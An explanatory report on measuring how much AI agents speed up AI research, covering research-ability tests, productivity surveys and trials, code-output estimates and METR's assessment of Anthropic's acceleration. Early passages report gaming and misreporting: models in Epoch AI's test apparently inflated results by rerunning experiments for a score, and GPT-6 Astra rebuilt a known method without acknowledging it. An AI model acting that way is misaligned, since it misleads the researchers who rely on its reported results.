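The models also struggled to make a known idea work. Newer models, released while Epoch AI was finishing the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and remembered details of it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but no model matched the original result. AI therefore can't execute every idea a person supplies, although that is a common summary of its abilities. Getting a new method to work takes many small judgements about whether a bad result comes from a bad idea or a faulty attempt.

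The test used only one human paper, and researchers publish their successes far more often than their failures. A typical human team with the same starting point and budget might also have failed to invent something as good as SDPO.

### Open questions, graded by experts

In both InnovationEval and TasteVal, the agents had a score to aim for. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without one. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings online. They gave each question to an agent, and members of the original research teams then graded the paper each agent wrote as they would any submission.

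One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments.

The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who made a prediction in advance had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

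Both papers still earned clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers thought the agents' early hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own first ideas, but the agents dropped those hypotheses after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent used even half of its budget for model use.

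The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the same faults as the human experts, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents needed to start again with a better design, but they only narrowed their claims and added caveats. A good human researcher might have seen at once that one of the listed faults ruined the paper.

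Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not inflate their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they hid or misrepresented data, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. They may have behaved differently because a paper has no single number that an agent can raise by rerunning an experiment.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures probably weren't specific to one model or program. Both models are now out of date, and newer ones might do better.

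Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference. That workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so passing was fairly easy. Reviews are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that a second review would have rejected about half of the papers it had accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that get in.

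### Choosing the question

In nearly all of these tests, people had chosen the problem. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* is an exception.

In that 2026 paper, a coding agent devised its own questions and turned them into five finished papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard for a workshop but below that for a main conference, and gave them low ratings for novelty and generality. Nobody calibrated those reviewers against human decisions, so the ratings are only a rough guide.

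*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a good research proposal. It measured how often each model preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers across 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. Random guessing would score 50% on average, and with only 92 pairs it could reach about 60% by luck.

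*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample. Six models read research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Models score well on this measure by predicting what people will do, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count against them.

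Political science shows a similar pattern. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### Why the results differ

The four largest tests of research ability seem to contradict each other, but they set very different standards.

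| Test | How the work was graded | Human standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weak-to-strong project | Score on a fixed scale | Two researchers, about a week | 97% of the gap, against 23% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Score for computing power used | Best expert attempt on a limited budget | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Owen and Bye | Score, with human checks | A successful published method | At most 15% of the human gain |
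| Kirgis and colleagues | Review by the original researchers | Acceptance at a leading conference | Two rejections |

A clear score helps agents a lot, because they can try many ideas with little effort and keep whatever works. Without one, they have to decide for themselves when the evidence is good enough, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did badly. But Epoch AI's agents had a score and still failed, so the human work they are compared with must matter too. It is easier to beat what two people did in one week on a problem with a lot of room for improvement than to start from an already strong method and match an idea that was good enough to publish.

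The difference is partly due to newer models, since Opus 5.5 came out after the models that failed the two harder tests. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also fell short of SDPO, even though they had seen the answer.

How much these weaknesses hold the companies back depends on how much AI progress requires original ideas. Anthropic argues that big conceptual advances are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work that agents do well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development consists of such work.

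OpenAI's researchers have given mixed evidence. In interviews for the company's November report, they complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

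## How much more a researcher produces

An agent that finishes a task helps a researcher only by the amount of time it saves. Suppose a task would take two hours by hand. With an agent, the researcher spends 10 minutes describing the task and 20 minutes checking the result, so it takes 30 minutes of the researcher's time and goes four times as fast. If the agent fails half the time and the researcher then has to do the task by hand, the average rises to 90 minutes, which is only 1.3 times as fast. The researcher can recover some of the lost time by doing other work while the agent runs.

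Uplift is how much a researcher produces with AI, across all their work, divided by how much they would produce without it. Estimates range from almost no gain to about 12x, partly because models improved so much between early 2025 and late 2026 and partly because people measure uplift in very different ways.

They also mean different things by "more". A serial uplift of 3x means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything, including thinking, three times as fast, while a parallel uplift of 3x means it is as useful as having three times as many researchers. A serial uplift is more useful than a parallel uplift of the same size, because a larger team has to divide the work, keep everyone informed and wait for whoever is slowest.

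### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. Computer scientists express this limit as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding (p = 0.5) and an agent makes coding ten times as fast (s = 10), the four hours of coding shrink to 24 minutes, while the other four hours stay the same. The researcher now finishes the day's work in 4 hours and 24 minutes, about 1.8 times as fast as before. Even if coding took no time, the other four hours would remain, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.

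The law also helps check large claims. For a speed-up of 4x, the work that AI doesn't help with can take at most two hours of the original eight-hour day. For 12x, it can take at most 40 minutes, including meetings and waiting for experiments to finish. Very high uplift is therefore hard to get from faster coding alone.

Anthropic reports that it has encountered this law outside code review as well. Its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

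A researcher who can get code with little effort will probably ask for more of it, and may try five versions of an experiment where they once had time for only one. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this change because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, only faster. How much the change helps depends on how useful the extra code is.

### What researchers say about themselves

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4x as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI models. The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they take on only because AI makes it easy. In the company's August 2025 survey, staff estimated producing 1.5x as much. Anthropic didn't ask the same people the same question in both surveys, so the increase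 is only a rough measure of the change.

Anthropic expects the true figure in March was somewhat lower than 4x. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's subtleties, and earlier research found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The company still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

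The comparison is difficult partly because respondents can't observe how much they would produce without AI. One Anthropic employee said in May that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Someone in that position has to guess how fast they would now be without AI.

In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for similar reasons. Anthropic had used the survey in its February 2026 risk report to support its claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence for this. It thought too few people had taken part and the answer options were too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get answers to such surveys that are right on average. Anthropic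 had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which would move the result of a ten-person survey by ten percentage points.

METR also objected that the argument overlooked what could happen before AI fully automates research. A model that tripled every researcher's output without being able to replace any of them could still speed up AI development a lot. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

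METR's review recommended a larger sample, finer answer options and different framing. Anthropic's March poll, run before the review was published, already had 130 respondents and produced a numerical estimate. But a larger sample can't fix poor calibration. If everyone overestimates their uplift by half, the average from a thousand people will be more precise but still too high by half.

The highest figure is also the least well documented. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate their uplift from internal models at about 12x. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic. Cotra takes the number seriously because it is close to a separate estimate of roughly 10x, which Cotra inferred from how fast Anthropic's models are improving. That estimate is very uncertain, so the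 two could easily agree by chance. The informal figure may also come mostly from the staff most enthusiastic about AI.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them. A researcher who thought agents were as good as quadrupling the team should have been willing to give up 75% of it.

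The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to say they would give up colleagues. Some may also have assumed they would still have older agents. Still, the answers suggest a much smaller uplift than 4x, at least at OpenAI, and researchers had to weigh agents against something they value.

### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial measures what people do with and without AI, so they don't have to imagine working without it. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task and compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

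Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values consistent with the data) from 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.5. If the staff in Anthropic's March poll overestimated by the same factor, the 4x they reported would fall to a little under 3x. They may not have made the same error, because the developers' mistake came partly from inexperience with AI, and Anthropic's staff use Claude constantly.

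The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the models in that trial are so old. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They had a median of ten years' experience and submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. Even a 38% cut, the optimistic end of the returning group's interval, corresponds to an uplift of only 1.6x.

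METR warns that these results are probably too low, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were often missing. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

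A trial can miss most of the uplift from AI if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 1.9x. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will show no effect.

A reanalysis of METR's data suggests that this happened to some extent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), estimates a speed-up of 6% across all tasks, 25% for the developer who gained most, and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could therefore tell to some degree which tasks AI would help with, and those were the tasks they had most reason to keep out of the trial. The reanalysis can't show how large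 the gains were on the tasks they withheld.

Agents also made time harder to measure. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long either took. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others produced work of different quality when they used AI, for example by including more tests or documentation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed developers up meaningfully, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

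A study can avoid this problem by comparing a newer model with an older one, so that nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run as fast as possible. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

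The pilot is good evidence that newer models help researchers more, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. For example, if Opus 4.6 had doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would have made them 3.6 times as fast as they were without AI. The task also has a clear score, which suits agents. And the pilot counted only people's active hours, so a model that works longer by itself could look better even if the job took just as long from start to finish.

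### What eight times as much code implies

Another approach is to infer uplift from what researchers produce. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person and asked how much more research that rise implies. Some colleagues disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

How much more a researcher produces with coding agents depends partly on substitutability, which is how well more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Left and right shoes can't substitute for each other, because a second left shoe is useless without another right one. Butter and margarine are close substitutes. Code and the rest of research are probably somewhere in between. A researcher with plenty of code can test ten ideas without first working out which is best, but more code won't make an experiment useful if it was designed to answer the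 wrong question.

Economists measure substitutability with a number called σ (sigma), which is 0 for shoes and high for butter and margarine. When σ is 1, the relation is simple:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa assumes that this share was half, and that AI doesn't help with other work at all. Uplift is then the eightfold increase in code to the power β, which is √8, or about 2.8x.

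For other values of σ, Kwa uses a more general formula. If g is how many times more code a researcher writes per hour of coding, M is the total rise in code and U is the uplift, then:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

When σ is 0, the first formula becomes Amdahl's law, with β as p and g as s, and the second makes M equal to U. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, code output could then at most double, but Anthropic's rose eightfold. Under that assumption, either code can partly substitute for other work, or people are writing a lot of code that adds little.

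Kwa considers the first possibility and works out what an eightfold rise would require at each level of substitutability.

| σ | Rise in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute for other work (low σ), researchers have little reason to write more of it, so only an enormous gain in coding speed could explain why they write eight times as much. That gain also frees most of their day for other work. If code is a good substitute (high σ), researchers spend nearly all their time on it, so a smaller gain in speed is enough to explain the increase. Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible because researchers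 would have to code more than 23 times as fast while spending less than 17% of their time coding.

The cancellation is partly a coincidence, because it is almost exact when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to eight.

The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at one half for simplicity while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. With σ at 1, uplift would be 1.9x if coding used to take 30% of researchers' time, and 4.3x if it took 70%. That share surely differs between people who build training infrastructure and people who mostly design experiments, and Anthropic's code figure covers both groups.

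AI also probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa models this by assuming a much smaller speedup for high-stakes code than for low-stakes code. In one version, researchers write low-stakes code about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. Across the cases Kwa finds plausible, uplift falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

The weakest point of all these calculations is that they assume a line of code is worth as much as a similar line was before AI. Agents may use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, a figure Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4x, and uplift drops to around 2x.

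Kwa doubts that wordiness can explain much more than that. At the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of Anthropic's code, the amount of code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the quarter after that. The newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced, so most of the later rise is probably additional code that serves a purpose.

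The code may serve a purpose that isn't worth much. Kwa describes colleagues at METR redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check, or building a tool to draw the dependencies between its tasks. People also write code because doing it with AI is fun. In the model, Kwa assumes that researchers spend their time wherever it helps research most. If they don't, the amount of code they write is a poor guide to its value.

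Evidence from outside the AI companies supports this objection. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) reports a study in which AI use increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases on GitHub, which are themselves only a step towards useful products.

Together, the objections could greatly lower Kwa's estimate. If AI code is 1.83 times as wordy and half of what remains is worthless, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.2x, and the simple formula gives an uplift of about 1.5x. Kwa thinks effects that large are unlikely and estimates an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone.

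The simple estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any help AI gives with reading papers, analysing results or drafting reports. If AI speeds up that other work by a factor of 1.3, the estimate rises from 2.8x to 3.2x. For the median answer of 4x in Anthropic's poll to be right, AI would have to double the speed of everything besides coding. An uplift of 12x would require about 24 times as much code and six times as much of everything else. Agents may well have increased code output that much by now in some teams, but a sixfold increase in everything else is hard to believe while people still make most of the decisions.

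Epoch AI estimated output in hours of human work rather than lines of code. It asked three AI models how long one experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into the public codebase of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate. That suggests real gains, but a change merged in one day may have taken many days to make, and AI models may be poor judges of how long people take.

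### Experiments per researcher

Much of the code in AI research exists to run experiments, so the number of experiments is a somewhat better measure of research activity than the amount of code. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter increased through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since it began tracking them in January 2025. They rose far less than the use of agents, which Emberson estimates has recently doubled about every month.

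Several things could explain the difference. Agents do a lot of work besides setting up experiments, and some of their effort produces nothing. The figure may also understate their effect, because it averages only over people who run experiments. If agents help twenty engineers each run their first experiment, the total goes up but the average may go down. A count of experiments also doesn't measure their quality. A researcher who uses agents to find bugs or rule out bad ideas before running anything could learn more from the same number of experiments.

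OpenAI cautions that its computing power has also grown significantly since 2025. If a team's computing power doubles and each person runs twice as many experiments, the added computing power alone may explain the increase. But the researchers may have been too busy to use it until agents took over the setup. The number of experiments rose along with Codex use, but OpenAI's data can't show which explanation is right.

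OpenAI also expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, which again follows from Amdahl's law. An agent can write the code for a hundred experiments overnight, but if the team has enough chips to run only five, the other 95 have to wait. Even if agents made a researcher much more productive at everything else, the gain would then come mainly from choosing better experiments to run.

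## How much faster AI itself is improving

Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier reference period. A company can double what each researcher produces and still see its models improve only a little faster, because developing better models also requires computing power for testing ideas and training.

The most thorough estimate so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Both conclusions are uncertain, and much of the evidence for them is secret.

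### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

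The data included scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try those models itself, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but it relied on Anthropic's measurements.

Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment. It removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can examine the benchmark results but have to take much of the remaining argument on trust. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of it had several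 plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about it.

### Turning test scores into a rate of progress

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because a test that no model could pass in 2024 may be too easy by 2026. Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if few of the benchmarks were run on both. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which it can also apply to models it hasn't released.

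METR plotted the scores against time to measure the rate of progress. For an unreleased model, the date is the day it became available to most of Anthropic's employees. The slope of the trend is the rate of progress in points per year, and acceleration is the slope after October 2025 divided by the slope before it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's graph, uses a recent trend of 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year.

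The 1.9x figure comes from METR's main analysis and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. It means that Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The index measures how much the models improved, regardless of how many were released. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the figure does not show that it was finishing models twice as often.

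The confidence interval understates the full uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1x to 2.9x. Much of this spread comes from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark jumps from 20% to 80%. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small improvement in ability could explain the jump, but if they range from easy to very hard, the model must have improved a lot. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't show which is right.

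METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the team agreed with this estimate, and METR said a true figure nearer 1.3x or 3x wouldn't be surprising.

### Other explanations for the rise

Models also improve when a company trains them with more computing power. If Anthropic's training compute had started growing much faster in late 2025, its models could have started improving faster without any help from agents. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw the internal figures and is confident that compute growth doesn't explain the speedup.

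Benchmark tuning is harder to rule out. A developer can raise its scores by training models on problems like those in the tests, without improving them as much at other work. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9x to 1.4x. At 1.9x, a year brings almost eleven extra months of progress at the old rate, compared with about five at 1.4x. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. The index may have understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparing them with heavily tuned models misleading.

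The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models kept climbing, which makes it much less likely that the company made one unusually good model and then returned to its normal pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could look like a single step up with Claude Mythos. Recent internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, in the system card (a safety document published with a model) for a Claude Haiku model, to 1.9x.

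dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. If both happened, part of the past year's gain was a one-off, and Anthropic's continuing pace is slower than 1.9x. The graph may also have fewer independent data points than it appears to, because two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model.

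Anthropic's faster progress may also come from catching up with OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through problems at length by using reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching good answers. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024, but showed a similar one in late 2025. In nostalgebraist's view, Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year or so later.

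This argument also makes it less likely that Anthropic's own index created the effect, because the change in late 2025 also appears in the ordinary ECI. It explains well why progress sped up when it did, but less well why it stayed fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks that some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. If a better training method were the only cause, Anthropic's pace should now hold steady or slow as the method's easy gains run out, whereas if agents are responsible, the pace should keep rising as they improve. One year of data is too little to distinguish a steady pace from one that is changing slightly.

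METR partly agrees with these objections. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It also noted that Anthropic's models had improved relatively slowly for a time before then, which makes the later rise look larger. By October 2026, METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9 in 1.9x, or 0.72, so Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.18 times its old rate without AI's help.

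The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

These figures mainly concern tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so models may be improving fastest on the tasks that benchmarks measure best. An agent could get much better at this work while still making the kind of mistakes that undermined the papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study. The acceleration in open-ended research ability could therefore be well below 1.9x.

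### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works backwards from METR's result and estimates the necessary uplift at about 10x.

The calculation uses "effective compute", which expresses a model's capability as an amount of computing power. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the difference between an older model and a newer one as how many times more computing power the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer one with the algorithms they had then, given about three months to adapt. Companies can raise effective compute by spending more on training or by finding compute multipliers, research advances that give the same capability for less computing power. The two multiply together:

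effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows fourfold and researchers find multipliers worth another factor of four, so effective compute grows 16-fold. A company progressing twice as fast would make two years' progress in one, increasing effective compute by 16 × 16, or 256-fold. If training compute still grows only fourfold, researchers have to find multipliers worth the remaining factor of 64. That is 4 × 4 × 4, or three normal years of research advances, so doubling the pace of overall progress requires tripling the pace of research advances.

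The required speedup in research depends on how much of past progress came from research. If research had supplied two thirds of the growth in effective compute instead of half, it would have to speed up by a factor of 2.5. Cotra considers 2.5x to 3x reasonable, but uses 2x to 3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers can't find compute multipliers by thinking and coding alone, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, a formula that economists use to describe how much two inputs produce together:

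research progress = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

Here L is researchers' labour, including AI's contribution, K is experiment compute, and A is a scaling constant. The exponent α (alpha), between 0 and 1, expresses how much labour matters relative to compute. Doubling both inputs doubles research progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 2^α. The inputs can partly replace each other, but a company that adds only one of them gains less and less from each addition. Kwa's simple formula for code and other work has the same form.

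Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are similarly important, which makes α one half. With experiment compute unchanged, research progress then grows with the square root of labour, so a company needs a 4x uplift in labour to double its progress and a 9x uplift to triple it.

Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10x because ideas get harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy advances sooner, so each new one takes more work. Before AI contributed much, steady growth in staff and computing power made up for this. The human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour to keep progress at its new speed, and the required uplift is higher after several months than at the start.

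Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and small changes in the starting figure alter it greatly. The table repeats the calculation for several of METR's results. These calculations assume that half of past progress came from training compute, that α is one half, and that AI caused all of the acceleration. They leave out the adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall acceleration | Source of the figure | Required speed-up in research advances | Required uplift |
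|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | Lowest alternative analysis | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| 1.4x | Models from all developers included | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 1.9x | Main analysis | 2.8x | 7.8x |
| 2.9x | Highest alternative analysis | 4.8x | 23x |

METR's results are thus compatible with anything from a modest to an enormous uplift. If AI caused only 80% of the rise in the main analysis, the acceleration would be about 1.7x, and the required uplift would fall from 7.8x to about 6x.

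Cotra's 10x is a serial uplift, meaning it is equivalent to researchers working 10 times faster rather than to having 10 times as many of them. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt thought even a 4x serial uplift at Anthropic was very unlikely. Agents have improved since then, but the two views still differ widely.

The choice of formula is also debatable. Greenblatt's model sets α at 0.55, so tripling research progress would take 7.4 times as much labour instead of nine. If experiments limited progress much more than the formula assumes, no amount of extra labour would double it. Davidson argues that METR's result rules out that extreme view because AI labour has already sped up progress by about 2x, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. This argument depends on the strength of the evidence that AI labour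 caused the speed-up.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes that evidence. Each chip available for experiments becomes more valuable when researchers have more ideas ready to test, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute in proportion to AI uplift. If labour and experiment compute both grew to 2.8 times what they would otherwise have been, then by the formula research progress would also be 2.8 times as fast, whatever the value of α. The uplift behind METR's main result would then be 2.8x, not 7.8x.

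Tadepalli estimates that this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. METR's confident finding about compute covers the computing power used to train models, not the power used to test ideas, so it doesn't settle the question. But a company can have an incentive to buy chips without being able to get them. And if Anthropic expanded its experiments because agents had made them more worthwhile, AI would still be an indirect cause of the resulting progress.

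### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. This casts some doubt on whether coding agents explain Anthropic's acceleration, since other companies that use them heavily should then be speeding up too. Google DeepMind's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited greater computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt.

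In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. He used the term loosely to mean AI helping to build its successors. His remark made the company's account less clear, though it could be consistent with the October report if agents made the difference only for the newest models, or if their help was replacing gains that used to come from easier ideas. An interview is also weaker evidence than an index, especially when the speaker has a product to promote.

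The public ECI scores of OpenAI's models show little sign that agents have changed the company's pace. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been roughly linear since. Its researchers' use of agents grew enormously in 2026. This is evidence against a simple link between agent use and faster progress, but public scores exclude unreleased models, and research done with agents in the autumn may not have reached a finished model yet.

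Timing could also explain part of the difference between the companies, since gains show up in an index only once a model is finished. METR saw benchmark scores for several of Anthropic's unreleased models, but no outside group has published a similar investigation of Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

### Anthropic's threshold

Whether the figure is above or below two matters in practice for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more powerful AI, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is for a single model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says even Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to doing. The other is for AI to double the pace of progress,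 so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline rate.

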